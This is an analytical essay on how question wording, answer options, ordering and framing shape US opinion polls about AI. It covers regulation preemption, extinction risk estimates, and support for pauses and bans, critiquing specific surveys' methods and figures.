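Leaving out the option doesn't necessarily change which side is ahead. Among people who took a side in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 78 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, an even larger share than chose a national policy in TechNet's survey. "Take the lead" is weaker wording because it leaves states a role, but the comparison suggests that TechNet's format enlarged an existing majority rather than creating one.

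Some survey researchers, notably Jon Krosnick, argue against offering "don't know" because they think it gives people who do have a view an easy way to avoid working out their answer. Such people probably account for some of the 33 percent who were unsure in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey. But 42 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, compared with 28 percent of heavy users, as one would expect if many unsure respondents really had no opinion. It is useful for a legislator to know that a third of the public has no view on who should regulate AI. Andersen and colleagues' questions about invented organisations show that people readily hide their lack of an opinion if the form lets them.

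### Middle answers in five national surveys

A middle answer differs from "don't know" because it lets people say they have considered both sides and come down in between. In experiments on other subjects, Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering a middle answer typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra people came fairly evenly from both sides, so the balance between the sides changed little.

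Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly chosen people from that year. Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The middle answer was chosen by 37 percent, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent expected more harm while 34 percent expected more good.

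Negative answers were 3 points lower in Pew's poll than in Quinnipiac's, and positive answers were 25 points lower, but Pew's middle answer may not be the only reason. The two questions measure different things, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel as worried as excited. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone in March, while Pew used an online panel in June. If the middle answer did cause the differences, it took people almost entirely from the positive side, contrary to what Schuman and Presser found.

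When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, 39 percent expected a negative impact, 18 percent a positive one and 35 percent an equal mixture. The negative and positive shares are each 16 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll, a pattern much closer to the classic result. Without a split ballot on a single question, nobody can say how much of either difference the middle answer caused.

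Negative views outnumbered positive ones in the other two surveys too. In Gallup's, which also had a middle answer, only 9 percent of respondents were positive. In the Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17 percent thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent thought it "extremely good". Five pollsters using five different questions found more negative than positive views, so the direction is hard to dispute, even if respondents had different technologies in mind when they heard "AI".

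The size of the negative group is much less certain. Toscano and Stone asked people to choose one of four descriptions of AI, with no middle option. Of the respondents, 36 percent chose "a big threat," 35 percent "concerning," 21 percent "intriguing" and 8 percent "exciting." They reported that 71 percent had a negative view, 32 points more than in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey. Many people probably find AI both concerning and intriguing, but they could choose only one.

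The label on the middle answer may matter too. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, only 19 percent called themselves "totally neutral" between excitement and concern, about half the 37 percent who chose Pew's middle answer. Pew's answer describes mixed feelings, which are different from neutrality. AIPI also let people say they were "somewhat" concerned or excited, so those with mild concerns did not have to choose the middle. The results support saying that more Americans are negative than positive, but whether most are negative depends on which answers the pollster offered.

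### Agreeing with both sides

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser tested it in the 1970s by asking one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and another group whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60 percent of the first group agreed, and so did about 57 percent of the second. When a third group had to choose between the two, 54 percent chose social conditions, so a politician who had seen only the first result would have been wrong about which view the majority held.

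Sponsors on both sides of the preemption debate used statements of this kind. In Common Sense Media's poll, 81 percent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Days later, 63 percent of TechNet's respondents agreed that no single state should be able to control how AI products are developed for everyone else. If both figures are right, at least 44 percent of voters would agree with both statements.

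That doesn't prove acquiescence, since the statements don't flatly contradict each other. A voter may want California to protect Californians without setting rules for Ohio. Each sponsor also made its statement very easy to accept. Common Sense Media's began with the claim that advances in AI are exciting but bring risks, which hardly anybody would deny. Another TechNet statement, which 69 percent agreed with, was that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards". Few people would want a city council to set such standards. To measure acquiescence, the sponsors would have had to give half their respondents the opposite statement, and neither reported doing so.

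TechNet ran a smaller test of wording in November. Half its sample saw a statement about "individual states" controlling AI development, and the other half saw "large states like California or Texas" instead. Agreement was 64 percent with the first version and 60 percent with the second, a gap small enough to be chance. Disagreement rose from about 17 to 23 percent, which is less likely to be chance. Naming California and Texas seems to have made some people think more carefully, perhaps because they live there.

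AIPI's single statements also drew more agreement than the restrictive options in its two-sided questions. In June 2026, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Later in the same survey, only 21 percent chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over mandatory safety measures. Acquiescence can't explain the whole difference, because a ban is a stronger demand than "should not" and "more powerful" covers more systems than "smarter than humans". Still, a legislator who saw only the 82 percent figure might expect far more support for such a ban than the same voters showed when offered an alternative.

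### What people hear first

An earlier question can give people something to compare a later one with. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 61 percent of Americans thought a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The figure was 48 percent among people first asked about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Not wanting another child may have seemed a weaker reason by comparison. The Cold War question about American reporters raised support instead, so pollsters can't always predict which way an earlier question will shift answers.

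TechNet's June questionnaire was fairly one-sided. Between their first choice and their second, respondents considered whether a "fragmented system" of state laws would help China, whether fifty changing sets of laws would hurt small companies, and whether a national policy would create more jobs. One question briefly mentioned the view that federal regulation is too slow. After these questions, support for a national policy rose by 5 points. A similar series in November raised it by 4 points.

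These changes are small compared with the 37-point gap between the TechNet and Demand Progress results in November. But they may understate the effect of order, because people like to be consistent and some will have repeated their first answer. Earlier questions also influenced TechNet's first result. Respondents had just said how concerned they were that China could be winning the race on AI, and whether a national standard was important so that America could set standards for the rest of the world. On the other hand, the second question began with a statement that respondents sometimes change their minds, which was close to an invitation to do so.

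Demand Progress primed its respondents in the opposite direction. Before asking about the bill to block state laws, it asked whether they trusted technology companies to put safety first (70 percent did not) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (78 percent thought so). Neither sponsor asked a random half of its sample the main question first, which would have been an easy way to measure how much the earlier questions affected the answers. The headline of TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), the press release for the June survey, used the 76 percent from the end of the questionnaire. The earlier 71 percent is the better estimate of what voters thought before they had heard most of TechNet's arguments.

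## What respondents mean by "AI" and "AI risk"

A poll with fair answer options can still measure something other than what its headline claims. Construct validity is the extent to which a question measures the attitude or belief it is supposed to measure. AI polls are prone to problems with it because "AI" and "risk" can each mean many things. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that AI worries her because a chatbot might take over her job. Even if she answered honestly and the pollster counted her answer correctly, a campaigner would be wrong to cite it as fear of human extinction, because her worry was about her job.

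### What people picture

In 2025 the polling firm Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, 42 to 41 percent, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In a Pew survey the same year, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The research firm Second Raven suspected that respondents had different things in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, it put Ipsos's statement about "products and services using artificial intelligence" to 500 US adults in October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing.

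Most respondents pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others thought of search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some imagined a distant future. The biggest divide was between those who considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, and those who also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance. In the first group, 62 percent said the benefits outweighed the risks and 10 percent disagreed. In the second, which made up 36 percent of the sample, 31 percent said the benefits outweighed the risks and 39 percent disagreed.

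Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about determined their answers "entirely", which goes well beyond its data. The firm did not assign people to the two groups at random, and it interviewed them after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI might have mentioned job losses only when the interviewer asked for a reason. To test whether thinking about society lowers support, the firm could have asked a random half of the sample to consider society before answering. Second Raven also promotes AI interviews as the fix for bad polling, so it has an interest in making ordinary polls look unreliable.

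The firm also did not reproduce the Ipsos result it set out to explain. In its poll, 50 percent agreed with the statement and 20 percent disagreed, a net of +30, compared with +1 in the Ipsos poll. About 30 percent took neither side, compared with 17 percent for Ipsos, so the answer options or the samples may have differed.

I would not rely on the exact split, then, but the general pattern is plausible.

 

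Surveys that ask the same people about themselves and about society find a similar gap. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that 40 percent of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent considered it that risky for themselves. The shares who saw large benefits were almost identical, at 22 percent for society and 21 percent for themselves. Worries about jobs seem to follow the same pattern as perceived risks. TechSpot reports that 30 percent of employed Americans feared AI would make their jobs obsolete, and quotes a Quinnipiac University professor who found more worry about the labor market as a whole.

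The meaning of "AI" can also change between surveys. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech and pictures as examples. Its 2026 question used only the term "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser notes that Pew treats the results as one trend, in which the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about 2:1 to more than 5:1. The wording change probably explains little of such a large rise. But even with identical wording, many people in 2021 would have been judging photo tagging and voice assistants, while people in 2026 were judging chatbots that can do parts of their jobs.

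### Changing the words for the technology

In a 2018 split-ballot survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether changing the term changes people's answers. Respondents said whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, with each person seeing only one of the three terms. Average agreement on a scale from -2 to 2 was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots", according to the appendix published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

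However, the statement was a weak test because hardly anyone favours careless management. Overall, 82 percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed, so a different noun had little room to raise support.

Zhang and Dafoe also showed respondents ten applications and asked which used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, again choosing one term at random for each respondent. Answers differed significantly by term for nine of the ten applications, most of all for industrial robots. People apparently pictured different machines depending on the term, but wanted all of them carefully managed.

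Naming a more powerful technology had a clearer effect. Respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The term meant roughly machines that outperform people at almost all paid work, so the drop was modest for such a large difference in capability.

Critics argue that phrases like "the model thinks" lead people to overestimate AI systems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed the responses of the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four groups read neutral seven- or eight-page explanations of either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and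 products.

For each technology, one group read a version with human-like language and another read a plainer version. In one passage, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers looked at 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an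 effect on views of AI's competence as a teacher.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. So reading can change people's views, even though the other participants' answers stayed steady. Although the articles were about large-scale risks, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed this group's views about humans losing control of AI.

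The result on safety testing needs some caution. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order, and the later questions may have invited more pessimistic answers. They also compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The result on society is stronger because the question was the same both times.

The experiment varied background articles rather than survey questions, and a single reading session can't show how years of headlines about "thinking" machines might affect people. But the results suggest that pollsters should worry more about which technology and use they describe than about whether their verbs make AI sound human.

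Responses about military AI, for example, differed between two questions that described different uses of it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 US adults. One question described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, then asked about AI in war. Most of the responses expressed opposition. Another question said the military had used AI to process data and identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, and a plurality expressed support.

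Slingshot Strategies attributes the difference to abstract versus specific wording, but the questions also described different uses of AI. A person can oppose weapons that choose whom to kill but still accept software that helps analysts sort data.

### Which harm, and who causes it

"AI risk" might mean losing a job, a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack, a fatal software failure, or human extinction. When Slingshot Strategies asked people how they felt about AI, the most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. So when no harm is specified, someone who tells a pollster that AI is risky is more likely to be thinking of those worries than of extinction.

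Naming specific problems may also raise the risk people report. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" an average likelihood of 45 percent, tied for the lowest among 15 global risks. For 13 specific issues, such as AI-assisted surveillance and cyberattacks, they gave average likelihoods of 58 to 71 percent that each would affect large numbers of people around the world. The figures are not strictly comparable, because an issue can affect people without harming them. Still, it would be odd to think cyberattacks using AI are likelier than harm from AI in general. The specific issues probably got higher figures because concrete examples are easier to imagine.

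Even a question about human survival does not specify the cause of the threat. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than an AI system that escapes human control.

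Quinnipiac made people choose which worried them more, and many presumably worry about both, so more than a third of Americans may worry about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A legislator who wants to know whether the public fears misuse or loss of control needs a separate question about each, because the two problems may call for different laws.

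### From "concerned" to "believe there is a risk"

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser summarised the answers by writing that 73 percent "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Concern is a feeling, whereas believing in a risk is a judgment about what might happen. Whether the summary is fair depends on how large a risk the reader imagines.

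If any chance above zero counts as a risk, the summary is fair and may even be an understatement. People who are concerned about something presumably think it is possible, and some who aren't concerned may still accept a tiny chance. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, only 13 percent put the probability of extinction from AI at zero, so about 87 percent thought there was at least some risk.

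But most readers probably take "believe there is a risk" to mean something more substantial. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, 46 points below Quinnipiac's figure. Voters differ from the adult population as a whole, and the polls were about four months apart, but a gap this large makes sense if many people worry about an outcome they consider unlikely.

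Some answers to the Quinnipiac University Poll's September question about human survival may also reflect a general unease about AI. In March the poll had asked how concerned people were about AI, without naming a harm. Eighty percent were concerned, including 38 percent who were very concerned. In September, 38 percent were again very concerned. Warnings about rogue AI agents had appeared in the news by then, so the fear may have been specific and real. But anyone who was very worried about AI in general could have given the same answer to both questions.

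David Moss, who wrote up Rethink Priorities' research, similarly criticized a 2023 Monmouth University question on which 55 percent were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He argued that such questions mix up how people feel with what they think will happen. A September 2026 poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was worded in terms of risk, and about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk". This wording comes closer to measuring belief, although "moderate risk" could mean a 1 percent chance to one person and a 30 percent chance to another.

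Respondents can think a risk is likely without making it a political priority. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their two. The headline says these voters "don't care", but the poll doesn't show that. They could choose only two issues, and some may have thought their grocery bills more urgent or doubted that politicians could do anything about AI.

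| Source | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Any probability of extinction above zero | 87% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern about a possible threat to survival | 73% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority | 59% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Belief that extinction is likely | 27% |
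| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI among the voter's two top issues | 6% |

A campaigner could describe any of these figures as the share of Americans who take AI risk seriously. The dates and samples differ, but most of the variation probably comes from the questions, since a person could fall into the first three groups and neither of the last two without contradicting themselves.

### What opponents of the extinction statement meant

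The 59 percent in the table comes from a question about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. The statement called for the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", and it compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 26 percent disagreed. They could have disagreed because they thought AI can't wipe out humanity, because they didn't consider the risk a global priority, or because they rejected the comparison with nuclear war.

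To find out which, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans through Prolific and asked for their view of the statement and their reasons. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

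Only 23 percent of the dissenters said that AI would not cause extinction, and some of those still wanted careful monitoring. Twenty-two percent said AI was not a threat yet. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. About 9 percent thought humans would keep AI under control, and 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction. A single explanation could count towards several themes.

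The study's figure of 23 percent for disbelief in extinction from AI is easy to misread. It covers only people who disagreed with the statement and gave this disbelief as a reason, as Moss explained to a reader who was surprised that it was so low. That is about 80 people, or 7 percent of everyone recruited. Others may have had the same doubt without mentioning it, including some who agreed with the statement.

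The study is good evidence that "disagree" covered several quite different opinions, including some compatible with support for AI regulation. But people's explanations are not always their real reasons, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, and the sample was unweighted, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

The 59 percent who agreed may have had equally mixed reasons. The researchers did not formally sort these respondents' explanations, many of which only repeated that AI was risky. Some may have agreed because they thought extinction was likely, others because even a small chance seemed worth reducing, and others because a call to prevent a disaster is hard to reject. A pollster could separate these reasons by asking whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how much governments should spend to prevent it.

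### Two percent or one in 30 million

Asking for a probability avoids vague words like "concerned", but the answers depend heavily on how people have to write the number. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says they came largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

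In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to estimate the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". It first gave them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimates were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

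The estimate for AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. An official doing a cost-benefit analysis could use answers from the same group of people to justify either enormous spending or almost none, depending on which estimate they chose.

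An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The effect has at least two possible causes, because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples. The format could matter because people mostly use percentages for fairly ordinary chances, like rain or an election result, and few would think to write 0.000003 percent. The examples of lightning and the presidency may also have lowered estimates by suggesting that very small numbers were normal answers. A pollster could separate the two causes with a split ballot of four groups, giving each format with and without the examples.

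Neither percentages nor "1 in X" frequencies are clearly better for expressing low probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies can be more useful for chances below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals. But it warns that "1 in X" confuses some people, who think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The Forecasting Research Institute has listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among the topics it wants to study.

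Percentage estimates also vary widely. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 and found a median of around 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent, and a headline could use either number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 70 percent among 89 people who had just attended a Harvard event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The survey question also counted severe disempowerment alongside extinction and assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded, which makes the outcome easier to believe.

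In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the estimated risk of extinction from AI relative to all causes was much more stable. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. The public's comparisons between risks may therefore be of some use, although its absolute numbers are close to useless for a cost-benefit analysis.

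## What "permission", "pause" and "ban" measure

Words for policies can be as ambiguous as words for risks. At the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI companies would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless they did something useful with it (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). He meant public tolerance, which people can withdraw without a change in the law. But "permission" can also mean a legal licence to build or release an AI system, or the consent of the writers and artists whose work a company uses to train one.

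### Three kinds of permission

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,052 American adults in March 2023 and published the results in *What does the public think about AI?* (2023). The survey touched on permission, pauses and bans. One question was which texts and images AI companies should be able to train on. Thirty-two percent said only work whose creator had given explicit permission. Another 19 percent would allow training unless the creator had opted out, and 21 percent would allow it on anything publicly available. The remaining 28 percent gave none of these answers.

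The opt-out group can strengthen either side's case. A writers' union could add it to the first group and report that 51 percent want creators to have a say. An AI company could add it to the third group and report that 40 percent would let companies train without asking, against 32 percent who would make them ask.

Public First also asked the same question about humans learning from other people's work, and 45 percent would allow learning from anything while 21 percent wanted explicit permission. When it asked people why they had answered differently for AI, 74 percent chose the explanation that humans and computers are different. Public First took this to mean that most had no worked-out reason. That seems fair, although the difference may still matter to them.

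The same respondents had much clearer views on legal permission. Half thought it was a good idea to create an agency for AI models like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Another 23 percent thought it was a bad idea, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group updated until 2024. An Ipsos poll on the same list found that 74 percent favoured requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications and 12 percent opposed it.

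Social permission is harder to measure, but Public First's respondents seemed fairly tolerant of AI. Thirty-nine percent felt positive about it and 20 percent felt negative. Only 24 percent thought banning new AI research was a good idea. People can accept an industry and still want the government to license it, as most do with medicines. They can also think training on public work should be legal and still resent the companies that do it.

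A poll can show a legislator which rule the public would prefer, but it can't supply the creators' consent. Even if 90 percent of Americans approved of free training, that wouldn't mean a novelist whose book a company had used had agreed to it.

### Not allowing and forbidding

The verb matters even when everyone has legal permission in mind. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Sixty-two percent of the first group said it should not allow the speeches, but only 46 percent of the second said it should forbid them, as Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) recount in *Investigating variation in replicability*. Researchers call this the forbid/allow asymmetry.

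Another paper, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, gives Rugg's figures as 75 and 54 percent, which match the first pair when people with no opinion are excluded. Together, the two pairs imply that about 21 percent would have allowed the speeches and about 39 percent would not have forbidden them, so changing the verb nearly doubled measured support for free speech.

The leading explanation is that indifferent people don't want to endorse either position, so they say no whether they are asked about forbidding or allowing. Hippler and Schwarz argue for it in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Rugg's numbers fit this quite well. If 46 percent would forbid the speeches and 21 percent would allow them, a third would do neither. About half of that third had no opinion, and the other half apparently said no to whichever question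 they heard.

Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. That could change what people think about the speeches. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), the Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman instead found that people hold similar attitudes whichever verb they hear, but translate them differently into yes and no. If she is right, neither question is more accurate, and a pollster learns most by asking both.

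Several later experiments found the same asymmetry. Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the difference was statistically significant in 35. But they reported an effect about three times as large as Rugg's, which is hard to believe for a change of verb, so the older experiments are probably better evidence.

A split ballot on AI could ask half the respondents whether the law should "allow" companies to build systems smarter than humans, and the other half whether it should "forbid" this. Rugg's result suggests that more people would say "no" to allowing it than "yes" to forbidding it, and that people with no firm view would make up most of the difference. A campaign for a ban could therefore report more support by asking the "allow" question and counting every "no" as support for the ban.

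Support for a ban may also be less stable once people hear arguments. Across the three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments for and against topics such as genetically modified crops and barbecues in parks. Their attitudes moved further from where they began when the question was about forbidding rather than allowing. The same may not happen with AI, but the finding is a reason to ask about a proposed ban both before and after people hear the arguments.

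### "Until proven safe"

Many AI polls add a condition instead of offering a plain choice between allowing and forbidding. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute is a campaign group that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on large AI experiments. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI.

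In the headline result, 64 percent wanted companies either to hold off on superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable" or never to build it. Only 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible". For expert-level AI, 40 percent wanted a halt until there was proof of safety and control, 17 percent said never and 5 percent said as quickly as possible.

The 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions. For expert-level AI, the conditional group was more than twice as large as the "never" group. The "never" share could well be higher for superhuman AI, but it would be wrong to describe all 64 percent as supporters of prohibition.

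It is also unclear what would count as proof. One respondent might imagine a year of laboratory tests, something like drug approval, while another might imagine a guarantee that no scientist could give, which is effectively a ban. A pollster could tell these respondents apart by asking who should judge the evidence and what should happen if scientists disagree.

The Future of Life Institute describes the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo, which it calls fast and unregulated. But someone content with the present pace would not necessarily choose that answer. Another 31 percent chose neither it nor either of the restrictive answers on superhuman AI, and some of them may have been fairly happy with things as they were.

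In the same survey, 73 percent favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37 percent backed both. These respondents may have wanted the pause only for advanced systems and slow development for the rest. Or they may have liked any proposal that sounded careful, in which case the survey can't show which policy they would choose.

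### Bans compared with safeguards

In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 63 percent of voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but the ban lost to mandatory safety measures, with only 21 percent choosing it. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that the ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. That is close to what the Future of Life Institute called an immediate pause, which 64 percent supported, about the same share that preferred AIPI's ban to no regulation.

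AIPI concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition. That seems right and fits the other surveys. Seventeen percent would never allow expert-level AI, 21 percent preferred AIPI's ban to safety measures, and 24 percent of Public First's respondents liked the idea of banning new research. The questions differ too much for the results to be averaged, but firm support for prohibition seems to be closer to a fifth of the public than to two-thirds.

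Respondents preferred mandatory safety measures to no regulation by 78 to 8. AIPI's wording made the choice fairly easy, because the regulated option mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, while the other option left users responsible for any illegal activity. Warning of slower medical research or of losing ground to China might have narrowed the gap, but it probably wouldn't have changed which option won.

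The survey also included questions about local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. These questions come closer to measuring Nadella's social permission, because a town can object to a data centre regardless of federal AI law.

| Choice offered to voters | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| No data centre / data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57 / 21 |
| No data centre / data centre with AI safeguards | 38 / 47 |
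| Data centre with AI safeguards / with no AI-specific rules | 73 / 6 |

The ban was worded the same way in the first two questions, so the new alternative presumably caused the 19-point fall in support for the ban. Its safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. Support for the ban fell from a majority to a minority even though none of these safeguards would lower neighbours' electricity bills.

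AIPI calls the restrictive answer a ban in its text but labels it "Do not allow" in one of its charts. If voters read the softer phrase, more of them might have chosen that answer than would have chosen one that said "ban" or "forbid".

AIPI also reports that federal oversight won in all eight "framings" it tested, with support between 59 and 78 percent. But most of these framings were different policies, so the range is not a wording effect. For example, mandatory safety testing before release had 71 percent support, and national-security testing of the most capable models had 59 percent. The results are good evidence that voters like many kinds of oversight, but they don't measure how much support for any one kind depends on its description.

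### Three wordings of a six-month pause

Soon after the open letter, YouGov asked 20,810 adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported the pause. Critics suspected that the introduction had inflated the figure, so a few days later, in April 2023, YouGov tested the wording in a split ballot with 1,000 adult citizens.

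YouGov showed one group only the question about the pause. A second group also saw the original introduction, and a third saw that introduction plus a statement that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Support for the pause was 57, 61 and 60 percent, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

Wording should matter little when every version describes the same policy, the answer options stay the same, and any extra text gives only reasons people would have thought of anyway. YouGov's experiment met the first two conditions, because all three versions ended with the same question. The polls on SB 1047, by contrast, changed the description of the bill itself.

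The third condition may have held partly by accident. Before asking about the pause, YouGov asked everyone about possible causes of human extinction, including AI, so people who saw the shortest version had just been thinking about the danger the open letter warned of. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the relevant consideration was already in mind, and the introduction could add little. The effect might have been larger in a survey that began with the pause question.

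The groups were also small, at roughly 330 people each, so a difference of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance. The introduction might have had no effect on support, or might have raised it by 10 points.

Other polls that year varied more than YouGov's three groups did. Rethink Priorities repeated the question in April with opposing views from technology leaders and a neutral answer option. AI Impacts lists two more polls from June and July.

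| Poll in 2023 | What respondents judged | Support / oppose (%) | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April | Six-month pause, after the letter's warning | 69 / 13 | +56 |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Six-month pause, no introduction | 57 / 22 | +35 |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Six-month pause, after the letter's warning | 61 / 19 | +42 |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Six-month pause, after the warning and criticism | 60 / 20 | +40 |
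| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause on some AI research, after views from both sides | 51 / 25 | +26 |
| YouGov, June | Six-month pause | 56 / 20 | +36 |
| AIPI and YouGov, July | "Legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49 / 25 | +24 |

The same question got 69 percent in one YouGov poll and 61 percent in the next, a bigger gap than any between the three wordings. News about the letter may have faded, and the earlier questions were different. The introduction accounted for about 4 points in the split ballot, but someone who compared the 69 percent with the later 57 percent could easily have attributed all 12 points to it.

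Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain why it found lower support for a pause. Its neutral answer option, which 20 percent chose, probably explains much of the difference too. But among people who took a side, 67 percent supported the pause, compared with 75 percent in YouGov's balanced version, so the answer options may not explain all of it.

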